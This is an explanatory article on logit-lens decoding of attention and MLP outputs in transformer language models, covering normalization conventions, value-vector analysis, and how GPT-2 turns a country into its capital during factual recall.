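# Logit-lens decoding of attention and MLP outputs in factual recall

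## How a layer's output can be read as words

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the prompt "The capital of Poland is", it computes a score for every word or piece of a word that could come next, and in a competent model "Warsaw" gets one of the highest scores. The model stores what it has learned about Poland in billions of numerical weights, not in a list of capitals that a person could read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use short factual prompts like this one as standard test cases. Such a fact has three parts: a subject (Poland), a relation (capital of) and an answer (Warsaw).

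The logit lens needs nothing beyond the model itself. It multiplies a vector from the middle of the computation by the matrix that the model uses to produce its output, then lists the words that score highest. When applied to what a single layer adds, it shows which words' scores that layer raises or lowers, and so suggests where in the network "Warsaw" replaces "Poland".

### Tokens, blocks and a running sum

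A model first splits its input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Most common English words are single tokens, while rarer names break into several. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token in the prompt, called the token's embedding. In the largest GPT-2, which has 1,558 million parameters, each embedding has 1,600 entries.

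The model keeps one vector for each position in the prompt, and its layers (48 in the largest GPT-2) update that vector one after another. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block collects information from the current and earlier positions, and it is the only route by which "Poland" can affect what the model computes at "is". Its output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads that work in parallel. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron; some papers say feed-forward block) then processes each position separately, using a matrix multiplication, a nonlinear function and a second matrix multiplication.

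Neither block overwrites the vector it reads. Each computes a new vector of the same size and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running vector the residual stream and described it as a channel through which all the blocks communicate: a block reads from the stream with one linear map and writes to it with another, and the stream does no processing of its own. The vector after the last layer, L, is therefore a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, obtain by unrolling the layers one at a time:

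x_L = x_0 + Σ (a_l + m_l), for l = 1 to L

Here x_0 is the embedding, a_l is the attention output of layer l (the vector its attention block adds), and m_l is its MLP output. The sum has 97 terms for the largest GPT-2 model.

The sum is exact, but the terms depend on one another. The MLP block of layer 10 reads a stream that includes the output of every earlier block, so m_10 would be different if a_3 had been different. Later blocks can also cancel what earlier blocks wrote. Elhage and colleagues observed that information persists in the stream until some block deletes it, and they found hints that certain neurons and heads do this by reading part of the stream and writing back its negative.

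It also matters where a model normalizes its vectors, or rescales them to a standard size. In GPT-2 and models that follow its design, each block normalizes a copy of the stream before reading it and leaves the stream itself unchanged. The original BERT model normalizes the stream itself after each addition. *Every Component Is a Lookup*, a 2026 paper on tracing predictions back through a model, notes that its decomposition relies on the GPT-2 arrangement and that BERT would need a different one.

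To make a prediction, the model applies a final normalization to x_L and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of "Warsaw" is the dot product of the Warsaw row with the normalized vector. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model makes a prediction at every position, but for a factual prompt the relevant one is at the last position, the final token of the prompt. The last subject position, the final token of the subject's name, also matters in these experiments because it is the first position where the model has read the whole name.

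### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, asked what comes out if one applies the model's last step too early. Take the stream after layer 12 or layer 33, treat it as though it were the final vector, and compute

lens(x_l) = W_U · Norm(x_l)

where Norm is the final normalization. This is the logit lens. (The original plots left out the learned part of the normalization; later papers usually keep it.) GPT-2 makes the idea natural because it uses the same matrix at both ends, to turn tokens into vectors at the bottom and vectors into logits at the top. Vectors at the two ends therefore translate into tokens by design. The open question was whether the vectors in between do.

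The outputs of intermediate layers can, to a large extent, be read as words. *interpreting GPT* shows the top-scoring token at every second layer as the largest GPT-2 processes a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The lowest layers give nonsense or words of roughly the right grammatical kind. Higher layers give sensible guesses, and the model's final choice often appears well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess of "oreceptor" gives way to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess is "million" and the final guess is a comma, but the true next word was "billion". The lens therefore shows the prediction the model is moving towards, whether or not it is correct.

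The top token is a crude summary, so the post also tracked how the model's final output token ranked at each layer. By the middle of the network, that token was usually among the leading candidates, even when another token ranked first. The post also plotted the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. These plots showed an abrupt jump at the first layer, after which the readings moved smoothly towards the final distribution.

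The jump puzzled nostalgebraist because it seemed to mean that the model discarded its input immediately. Commenters objected that the divergence is not a true distance and suggested comparing each layer with the input instead. In the resulting plots, the jump was smaller, and the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,000. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word reaches the top rank only in the very last layers. The model must have carried the information through the earlier layers in a form that the unembedding matrix does not pick up. A word's absence from a layer's reading is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information at that layer.

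The evidence for all this was plots of a handful of passages, with no averages over a dataset. The post presents the lens as a partial view that misses other information in the vectors, and later surveys agree. Barez and colleagues call the method correlational because a decoded token shows at most what information could be recovered from the vector, and decoding it does not test whether the model uses that information.

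The logit lens would fail on a network that computed exactly what GPT-2 computes but also rotated the vector in some arbitrary way at every layer. All the information would survive, but every intermediate reading would be gibberish. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why trained transformers tend not to end up like that. First, every block computes x + f(x), which keeps the old coordinates by default, whereas f would have to produce a rotation at every layer. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire stream, together with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The lens would still work in that case because the unembedding matrix would rotate too. A change of coordinates between one layer and the next would spoil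 the readings. nostalgebraist's two reasons make large changes of this kind unlikely but don't rule out moderate ones, which is one explanation for the poor readings in early layers.

### What the stream holds and what a block adds

So far, the lens has been used to decode the whole stream, which gives the model's prediction up to that point. *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, part of the documentation for the TransformerLens analysis library, gives an example using a tiny eight-layer model and the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". It lists the rank of "road" at each stage, with the top token ranked zero. The rank is 4,442 at the embedding, then 382, 982, 1,160, 408, 145, 78, 387 and 6 after successive layers. The last layer evidently did a lot to promote "road", but the ranks don't show whether its attention block or its MLP block was responsible, or whether the two had opposing effects.

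For that one has to decode the block's own output, a_l or m_l, before it disappears into the sum. In 2021 nostalgebraist added a notebook that explored the contributions of the attention and MLP blocks, and the practice is now common. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, for example, write it as

logits = U · LayerNorm(z)

where U is the unembedding matrix and z is either the attention output or the MLP output of one layer at the last position. The formula looks the same as before but answers a different question. A token can top the stream at layer 30 because a block at layer 18 put it there, while the blocks of layer 30 push it down. In the other direction, a block's output can have "Warsaw" as its top token and still be too short a vector to change the stream's reading.

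A block's direct contribution is the amount its output adds directly to the model's final logits, and papers call the measurement of this amount direct logit attribution. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes it as an extension of the logit lens that focuses on individual components. A component can be a block, an attention head or an MLP neuron, since each adds its output to the residual stream. The measure includes only the component's direct path through the stream to the output, and excludes whatever later blocks compute from the same vector.

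### Two conventions for normalization

One obstacle remains. The model applies its final normalization to the whole of x_L, and a component is only a part of x_L.

Many recent models, including the Llama 3 and Mistral models that Yan and Jia study, use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average of its squared entries) and multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, then divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a gain and adds a learned bias β. In both cases the divisor depends on all the terms of the sum together, so normalizing the sum gives a different result from normalizing each term and then adding.

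The first convention takes the divisor from the actual run and holds it fixed. Call it s, the root mean square of the real final vector. With s fixed, normalization becomes a linear map, and the direct contribution of a component c to the logit of token t is

w_t · (γ ⊙ c) / s

where w_t is the unembedding row of t and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Contributions computed this way add up, over the embedding and all the blocks, to the logit that the model really produced. Yan and Jia follow this convention, as does the TransformerLens library, whose documentation gives the reason briefly: the scale belongs to the entire stream, so one has to reuse the stored value and not compute a new one for each part. The same choice appears in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of prompts that forbid the model to say a certain word. Because the units are common to all components, that paper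 can set the MLP blocks and the attention blocks side by side: +12.4 logits for the forbidden word against −0.8 where the model said it anyway, and +9.7 against −1.2 where the model obeyed.

Under the second convention, each output goes through the final normalization by itself, as if it were the complete residual stream, so the readings do not add up to the final logits. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024), which studies small models that continue numerical sequences, treats each attention head's output this way. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes decoding attention and MLP outputs by substituting them into the ordinary lens formula.

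An invented model makes the difference concrete. It has one layer, vectors with two entries, a vocabulary of three tokens, and RMSNorm with no gain. The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for Poland, (0, 1) for Warsaw and (0.5, 0.5) for Paris. At the last position the embedding is (0.2, 0), the attention output is (2, 0.2) and the MLP output is (−1.5, 2.5). The sum is (0.7, 2.7). Its squared entries are 0.49 and 7.29, their average is 3.89, and the root of that is 1.972. Dividing every vector by 1.972 and taking dot products with the three rows gives these contributions:

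| Vector | Poland | Warsaw | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Attention output | +1.01 | +0.10 | +0.56 |
| MLP output | −0.76 | +1.27 | +0.25 |
| Final vector | +0.35 | +1.37 | +0.86 |

Each column adds up to its last row. Softmax turns the final logits into probabilities of 18 percent for Poland, 51 for Warsaw and 31 for Paris. In this model, the attention block adds the subject, and the MLP block removes it and adds the answer.

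Normalizing each vector by itself changes the attention and MLP readings only moderately, because those outputs have root mean squares of 1.421 and 2.062. The attention output then reads Poland +1.41 and Warsaw +0.14, and the MLP output reads Poland −0.73 and Warsaw +1.21. The embedding has a root mean square of only 0.141, so normalization raises its contribution to Poland to +1.41, fourteen times its real share. The readings sum to 2.09 for Poland, 1.72 for Paris and 1.35 for Warsaw, the reverse of the model's ranking.

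For a single component, the logits under the two conventions differ only by a positive factor, so the order of the tokens and the sign of each logit stay the same. Either convention therefore works for reporting the top token of each block's output. The fixed scale is needed to show that layer 20 matters more than layer 12, or that MLP blocks contribute more than attention blocks.

A LayerNorm bias complicates both. LayerNorm adds β after the division, so β contributes the same logits, W_U · β, to every prediction. A correct decomposition counts these logits once, as a separate term. An analyst who passes each of GPT-2's 97 vectors through the complete LayerNorm adds them 97 times, and the tokens that β favours turn up in every reading. Rescaling a vector can then also change the order of its tokens, because the added constant does not scale with it. Biases inside the attention and MLP blocks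 cause less trouble because they are the same for every prompt and so, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* remarks, carry no information about the particular input.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, a 2026 paper on how the order of training data shapes a model, holds the standard deviation at its value from the run. It calls this fixed scale an approximation and finds that the contributions approximately add up to the correct token's logit. For a single run, the sum is exact once the bias has its own term. The contributions only roughly predict what would happen without a component, because removing it would also change the scale. In the invented model, removing the MLP output leaves a stream of (2.2, 0.2), with a root mean square of 1.562, and Poland's logit becomes 1.41. Subtracting the MLP's contribution listed in the table would have predicted 1.12. For a similar reason,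 Chughtai and colleagues warn that the same head's contribution varies a little from prompt to prompt with the length of the accumulated stream vector.

### Reading the numbers

In the table, the attention block adds 0.10 to Warsaw's logit but makes Warsaw less likely, because it raises the logits of the three tokens by 0.56 on average. Softmax ignores any constant added to all logits, so a logit has meaning only in comparison with others. Subtracting the average leaves +0.46 for Poland, zero for Paris and −0.46 for Warsaw.

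Centring means subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary from each logit, which can be done once for all outputs by subtracting the average unembedding row from each row of the matrix. Chughtai and colleagues centre their logits before they count a contribution as positive, while Yan and Jia read a positive raw logit as promotion and a negative one as suppression. How much this matters in a real model depends on how strongly a block's output aligns with the average row, which a plot of raw logits does not show. Centring does not affect comparisons between tokens within such a plot, because it shifts all their logits by the same amount.

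Centring also has a weakness. The average runs over tens of thousands of tokens, most of them irrelevant to any question about capitals, so a block that raises every European city will show a clearly positive value for Warsaw. To find out what separates the answer from a plausible rival, researchers use the logit difference, here Warsaw's logit minus Paris's. The common constant cancels, so no centring is necessary. In the invented model, the embedding contributes −0.05 to this difference, attention −0.46 and the MLP +1.01. The result depends on the rival chosen. A component that raises all capital cities equally cancels out of a comparison between two capitals, although it helps the model produce the answer. The TransformerLens documentation calls the choice of tokens important and difficult, and advises looking at a component's effect on the whole vocabulary as well.

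A rank is easy to understand and needs neither centring nor a common scale, so it is convenient for reporting that a word is near the top. But it doesn't show how strongly the output favours that word. Even a near-zero output vector has a top token, and a move from rank 4,000 to rank 400 may reflect a very small change in logit if thousands of tokens lie close together. Probabilities do not add across blocks. In the invented model, the attention output decoded alone gives Warsaw 20 percent, the MLP output alone gives it 67, and the full stream gives it 51. A probability computed from a single block's output also describes a prediction that the model never makes. For measuring the effects of interventions, Rai and colleagues recommend the logit difference, and they add that probability can miss components that suppress the correct answer.

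Each of these scores applies to a single token, but answers are often longer, so the usual convention is to score only the answer's first token. When Mistral-7B-Instruct lists songs by Ed Sheeran and is about to print "Shape of You", Yan and Jia measure the logit of "Shape". This is reasonable because the first token is the one the model has to choose at that point, and for most capitals and countries it identifies the answer. For other kinds of answers, the first token can be ambiguous. Asked for Meryl Streep films, the Llama model in the same paper names "The Devil Wears Prada" and "The Iron Lady". If a layer's output promotes "The", the reading doesn't show which of the two films it favors, or whether it favors a film title at all. Subjects can be ambiguous in the same way, since a block that carries "Colosseum" forward may show up in a reading only as the name's first fragment.

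### Tests that change the computation

The methods described so far read the model without changing it. To learn whether a component matters for the answer, researchers change something and run the model again. Most studies of factual recall combine decoding with at least one such test.

Ablation removes a component's output and measures how much the prediction changes. The simplest form replaces the output with zeros. The network may never have received such an input in training, so performance can drop because the replacement is unusual rather than because the component is missing. Many papers therefore replace the output with the component's average output over other prompts, or with its output on one other prompt. Rai and colleagues explain that an average can be unusual too. If a component's outputs lie on a circle, for example, their mean is the centre, where no real output falls.

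Patching replaces a component's output, or the whole stream at one position, with the corresponding vector from a run on a different prompt. Lincroft and colleagues take the stream at the token "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower" after layer 20 and insert it at the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", so the vector was enough to carry the answer over, even though the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for that vector.

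Causal tracing is a form of patching that starts from a damaged run. The experimenter adds random noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model no longer predicts the answer, then restores single vectors to their undamaged values to see which ones bring the answer back. Yan and Jia use it to find the positions and layers that matter, and measure success by the recovered probability of the answer.

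Attention knockout is a more selective test. It sets the attention weights from one position to another to zero at chosen layers, which shows whether information has to travel along that route, for instance from the subject to the end of the prompt. Yan and Jia combine it with decoding by reading each MLP output as logits with and without the knockout, then subtracting the two sets. An MLP block has no direct access to other positions, so the difference shows what the block computed from the information that attention brought from the cut-off position.

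## What MLP blocks write in GPT-2 and a Wikipedia-trained model

An MLP output is a sum of several thousand vectors stored in the block's weights, each scaled by an amount that depends on the input. Each stored vector has its own list of top tokens, which is often easier to understand than the list for the whole output.

### A weighted sum of value vectors

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described the MLP block as a kind of memory. Its first matrix holds a list of vectors called keys, and its second matrix holds an equally long list called values. The block takes the dot product of its input x with each key k_i, applies the nonlinear function f, and uses the result as the weight of the matching value v_i. Leaving out bias terms,

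MLP(x) = Σ m_i v_i, with m_i = f(x · k_i)

Here m_i is the coefficient of value i, a single number that changes with the prompt. The value vectors are the same for every prompt. Each key and its value make up one neuron. Newer models such as Llama 3.1 compute the coefficient as a product of two terms, each with its own input vector (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*), but the output is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors.

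The 2020 experiments used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students read the 25 passages that most strongly activated each of 160 keys and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers the pattern was often a shared last word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In layers 1 to 10, a value's top token almost never matched the next word in the passage that most strongly activated its key. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, compared with the 0.0004 percent expected by chance.

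Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what each term of the sum, which they call a sub-update, does to the prediction. Let e_w be the unembedding row of token w, and add a single term m_i v_i to the stream x. Then

p(w) ∝ exp(e_w · (x + m_i v_i)) = exp(e_w · x) · exp(e_w · m_i v_i)

The first factor is the weight w already had. The new term multiplies it by exp(e_w · m_i v_i), so a score e_w · m_i v_i of 0.7 roughly doubles the weight and a score of −0.7 roughly halves it. The 2022 paper treats any positive score as raising the token's probability, but only the score's size relative to other tokens' scores matters.

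The score is the product of the coefficient m_i, which depends on the prompt, and e_w · v_i, which does not, so an analyst can rank the whole vocabulary for a value vector without running the model. A positive coefficient leaves that ranking unchanged, and a negative one reverses it. Negative coefficients occur in GPT-2, sometimes among the strongest terms.

The derivation leaves out GPT-2's final normalization. To see whether this matters, Geva and colleagues listed the top 30 tokens of every GPT-2 value vector with and without it. The two lists shared 64.5 percent of the tokens that appeared on either, or about 23 of each list's 30, so the theme of a list is more reliable than any particular token on it.

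### Labelling the top tokens

For the 2022 annotation study, graduate students in language processing looked for patterns in the top 30 tokens of ten randomly chosen value vectors per layer, 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2 and 160 from the Wikipedia model, WikiLM. A pattern had to cover at least four of the 30 tokens to count as a concept. One GPT-2 vector, for example, had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi" near the top, and another had "which", "whose" and "whom". The students did the same for ten whole MLP outputs per layer and for random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

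| Share of top tokens that fit a concept | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole MLP outputs, without stopword concepts | 11.8% | 19.7% |
| Whole MLP outputs, with stopword concepts | 46% | 39.4% |

Stopwords are very common words such as "the" and "of", and the paper groups punctuation with them. Including them hardly changes the figures for single value vectors, but it raises GPT-2's figure for whole outputs from 11.8 to 46 percent. The top tokens of a whole output are therefore often recognizable, but most are words that could appear in any sentence.

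The random vectors show how easily people find patterns in lists of words. In WikiLM, however, the patterns in random vectors were all names rather than semantic or syntactic groups, and names make up much of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, the students assigned 24.9 percent of the real vectors' top tokens to semantic concepts, compared with 4 percent for random vectors. The figures for real vectors may be too low, since the students had to judge word fragments and rare words without context. WikiLM's vocabulary consists of whole words, and its annotators saw short definitions, which may explain some of its lead over GPT-2.

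Readable value vectors appeared at every depth, including the lower layers, where the 2020 study had found almost no match with the next word. Geva and colleagues conclude that a value vector usually represents a general concept rather than favouring one particular next token.

An intervention supports the labels. The researchers picked ten GPT-2 value vectors whose top tokens included words like "safe", "thank" and "peaceful", and set their coefficients to 3, a fairly high value. On 1,225 prompts that tend to draw toxic text from language models, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent. Ten vectors that an automatic filter had rated as non-toxic lowered it only to 52.7 percent, so the particular concepts mattered. Text prediction got somewhat worse, with perplexity (lower is better) rising from 21.7 to 25.3.

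Still, almost two thirds of the top tokens of GPT-2's value vectors fitted no concept. Neurons in newer models are also hard to interpret. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) had one annotator judge 50 neurons from the middle of Gemma-2-2B by the texts that activated them most, and 36 showed no clear pattern. Of 50 features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's vectors into simpler features, 35 also showed no clear pattern. Avrahamy and colleagues attribute the problem to neurons that mix several concepts. They split each neuron's weights into directions that act strongly on only a few tokens, then tested whether texts about a direction's concept activated the neuron more than unrelated texts did. Depending on the model and layer, 46 to 71 percent of the directions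 passed, compared with 33 to 49 percent of sparse autoencoder features.

### Following one token through an unreadable output

An MLP block's whole output is hard to read because it mixes so many terms. The 2020 study found that, across 4,000 passages, 10 to 50 percent of WikiLM's 4,096 neurons per layer were active at a time. In every layer, the MLP output's top token matched none of the value vectors' top tokens in at least 68 percent of cases. Geva and colleagues measured each term by its coefficient times the length of its vector, and found that the ten strongest terms typically make up only about 5 percent of a layer's total.

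An invented MLP output with three terms shows what this does to a reading:

| Term | Warsaw | Kraków | Paris | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish places | +2 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital cities | +2 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Common words | 0 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| MLP output | +4 | +3 | +3 | +5 |

The top token of this output is "the", which gives no information about Poland. Without the common-words term, the top token would be "Warsaw", although no single term ranks it first. The output's score for Warsaw is +4 in both cases. A token's score is exactly the sum of its scores from each term, e_w · MLP(x) = Σ m_i (e_w · v_i), but the top token depends on which of tens of thousands of these sums is largest. A researcher who already knows the answer can therefore measure how much each block promotes it, even in layers where the top tokens look meaningless. However, the +4 does not show which concepts produced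 it, and the method only covers tokens that the researcher thought to track.

*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lists both the stream's top ten tokens and the ten most influential value vectors for each layer. When a user edits a fact, the tool also reports the rank of the chosen answer, however low. In GPT-2 XL, given the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", nothing related to South Africa enters the stream's top ten until layer 39, where "Cape" is eighth. "South" reaches first place at layer 42. The top-ten lists alone cannot show whether "South" had been climbing before that.

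### Promotion and suppression

The 2020 paper found that when the residual stream's top token changed after an MLP block, the new top token was rarely the top token of the MLP output itself. It suggested that the block might be lowering the old top token's score, so that another candidate ranked first, rather than raising the new token's score.

The 2022 paper tested this on 2,000 Wikipedia sentences, using WikiLM and a larger, 24-layer GPT-2. It compared saturation and elimination events. In a saturation event, an MLP output lifts the model's eventual prediction to first place in the stream, where it stays until the end. In an elimination event, an MLP output pushes the current top token down the ranking; the paper used the largest such drop in each sentence. For both kinds of event, it computed the scores that the ten strongest terms gave to the rising or falling token.

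| Model and event | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM, saturation | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM, elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

When a token rose in rank, at least one term raised its score strongly. When a token fell, the terms raised and lowered its score by about the same amount, with a mean near zero. Geva and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks work mainly by promoting tokens, and that the previous top token loses its place because others overtake it.

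The evidence for strong promotion is better than the evidence against suppression. The ten strongest terms are a small part of the output, and thousands of weaker ones could together lower a token's score. The scores are also uncentred, so a mean near zero does not by itself rule out suppression relative to other tokens. The test used ordinary sentences, so it doesn't isolate the MLP blocks that build up information about a subject or map a country to its capital.

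The pattern changed in the last layers, where some of the strongest terms gave the top token very negative scores. This happened in layers 23 and 24 of GPT-2 and layers 14 to 16 of WikiLM. The paper traced the extreme scores, both positive and negative, to under 2 percent of the value vectors. Some of these vectors are in the upper layers and promote rare tokens, while others occur throughout the model and promote common words. These vectors were active mostly on very short inputs or where the next token was obvious.

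*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) revises the conclusion for these late layers. It examines the output weights of every neuron in five 24-layer GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. Neurons that raise the probability of a small, coherent set of tokens become more common from about the middle of the network. Near the end, suppression neurons, which lower the probability of such a set, outnumber them. Five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, show largely the same pattern. One neuron promotes numbers that look like years, and another suppresses tokens containing an opening parenthesis. Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. The paper proposes that they reduce the model's confidence in plausible but uncertain guesses, which would make that confidence more accurate.

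The same study found a last-layer neuron whose large output weights have hardly any direct effect on the logits, so its influence barely shows in token scores. When the researchers fixed its activation at higher values, the final normalization divided the residual stream by a larger number, which shrank the differences between logits and made the model less certain. Calculating the neuron's direct contribution with a fixed normalization scale leaves out this effect.

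### Query Lens

Most neurons also have later blocks above them, which read what they write. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, extended the logit lens to include those blocks' responses. They work mainly with features from sparse autoencoders, which have a key and a value just as neurons do. The score that a value vector v_i gives to each token becomes

W_U · (I + J_n) ··· (I + J_1) · v_i

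where blocks 1 to n are the attention and MLP blocks that come after the feature. J_k is the Jacobian of block k, a matrix that describes how the block's output responds to a small change in its input, and I is the identity matrix, which passes the vector on unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets gives W_U · v_i, the ordinary logit-lens reading, plus one term for every route through later blocks. A second version carries the key back through the earlier blocks to the token embeddings, to find which input tokens would activate the feature.

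In GPT-2 Small, the logit lens decodes one first-layer feature as a jumble of tokens that includes "resil", "soDeliveryDate" and "Haram", while Query Lens gives "forestry", "deforestation" and "WWF". To test these results, Lee and colleagues compared each method's top 25 tokens with the 25 that rose most in rank when they forced the feature on. In GPT-2 Small, the overlap was 15.2 percent for Query Lens and 12.6 percent for the logit lens. On the input side, the backward version of Query Lens listed 39.3 percent of the tokens that most activated a feature in real text, compared with 7.8 percent for decoding the key directly. Query Lens also scored higher in the two Gemma 3 models and the Qwen3 model they tested. Its lead was wider for values in early layers and keys in late ones, where more blocks separate the feature from the model's output or input.

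Query Lens also works on transcoders, sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. In three sizes of Qwen3, it was better than the logit lens at identifying both the tokens that activate a feature and the tokens the feature promotes. However, its scores cannot replace direct contributions in a layer-by-layer account, because adding them up would count some effects twice. If an early MLP output causes a later block to promote "Warsaw", the early output's score includes that effect, and the later block's own output contains it too.

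## From country to capital in GPT-2

Researchers can follow two words through a network as it answers a question about a capital city: the country, which is in the prompt, and the capital, which usually isn't. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, followed both words through the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium and five other models. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, did the same in the 12-layer GPT-2 small and tried to identify which heads and MLP blocks turn the country into the capital. Both papers number layers from zero, so the last layer is 23 in GPT-2 Medium and 11 in GPT-2 small.

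### Poland first, Warsaw later

In Merullo and colleagues' main example, the prompt answers one question, the capital of France, and then asks for the capital of Poland. They applied the logit lens to the residual stream at the last position after each layer. Up to layer 14, the top token is one such as "A", "No" or "St". "Poland" ranks first from layer 15 to layer 18, and "Warsaw" from layer 19 to the end. Within layer 19, "Poland" still ranks first after the attention block adds its output, and "Warsaw" replaces it after the MLP block adds its own.

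The paper describes this as applying a function, get_capital(x), to an argument. In argument formation, the subject becomes the top token decoded from the residual stream. In function application, the answer abruptly replaces it. In saturation, the answer remains the top token through the remaining layers.

To check the pattern over many prompts, the researchers used 248 countries and territories and two tasks that involve no facts about the world: giving the past tense of a verb, and capitalizing a colour word ("brown" to "Brown"). For each layer they plotted the mean reciprocal rank of the subject and of the answer. This is the average of 1/rank, and it equals 1 if the word always ranks first. The subject's curve rises and then falls, and the answer's curve rises as the subject's falls, so the two form an X. Most of the models show it, from GPT-2 small with 124 million parameters to BLOOM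 with 176 billion. The X is sharper in larger models, and it appears at about the same relative depth in all of them, with the answer overtaking the subject roughly two thirds of the way through the layers. The plots include only questions that the models answered correctly.

The subject can also appear without the answer coming after it. When the prompt had no solved example, "Poland" was the top token from layer 18 to layer 22 in GPT-2 Medium, and "The" replaced it in the last layer.

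This evidence comes from decoding, which shows the order in which the country and capital appear but not whether the model computes the capital from the country. *MicroLens* (2026) tested that step in Google's Gemma-3-4B with prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the last position, the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens, decoded the state before the capital in 92 percent of the American prompts. The median layer was 23 for the state and 27 for the capital, out of 34. Swapping in another state at that position made the model name a state. If the model derived the capital from the state there, it should have named the other state's capital.

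### Moving the MLP vector to unrelated text

Merullo and colleagues also tested the other half of their account, the function. They saved the output of the layer-19 MLP from the Poland question and inserted it into runs on text unrelated to capitals. Each new prompt gave three random words and a country, then repeated the three words, as in "table mug free China table mug free". The model predicts "China" next, so "China" ranks first when the stream is decoded at the last position. They then replaced the MLP outputs of layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector and looked for "Beijing". They also tried American states, and repeated the procedure with a vector saved while the model turned "abolish" into "abolished".

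| Expected word | Average rank, unmodified model | Average rank, saved vector | Vector had no real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | about 10th | about 3rd | 37% |
| Capital of a US state | about 17th | about 4th | 20% |
| Past tense, regular verb | about 7th | about 3rd | 19% |
| Past tense, irregular verb | about 6th | about 3rd | 22% |

The national capital became the top token in 21.3 percent of cases, and the past-tense form did in 7.8 percent. Capitalization worked best. The capitalized form became the top token in 53.5 percent of cases, and only 4 or 5 percent showed no real effect.

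The average ranks come from mean reciprocal ranks, which give the most weight to the best results. For example, a word that ranks 1st in one prompt and 100th in another gets an average rank of about 2nd. Since 21.3 percent of the capitals ranked 1st, an overall average of about 3rd means the rest averaged 6th or 7th.

When the vector failed, the country usually remained the top prediction. Sometimes a wrong city ranked first instead, such as Vienna for Armenia. The paper suggests that GPT-2 Medium has only weak associations between less famous countries and their capitals, and finds that names split into several tokens cause further errors.

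It may seem odd that one fixed vector can produce a different capital for each country. Suppose that the vector o goes in at the very end of the network and the normalization scale doesn't change. It then adds the same amount, w_Beijing · o, to Beijing's logit regardless of which country is in the stream, so the choice between capitals has to come from the stream itself. Here is an invented case:

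| | China | Beijing | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Saved vector | −4 | +2 | +3 |
| Stream after | 5 | 8 | 6 |

The vector came from a question about Poland and favours Warsaw slightly, but Beijing still ranks first because it already scored well above Warsaw in the stream for China. If the stream associates a country only weakly with its capital, another city can rank first, which would explain the Vienna error. In the real experiment, the vector was added from layer 18 onwards, so later attention blocks could also respond to it.

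### Recall as addition

Word2vec, a 2013 method for representing words as vectors, became famous for sums such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. The transplanted vector works similarly, as a "capital of" vector that gives Beijing when added to China.

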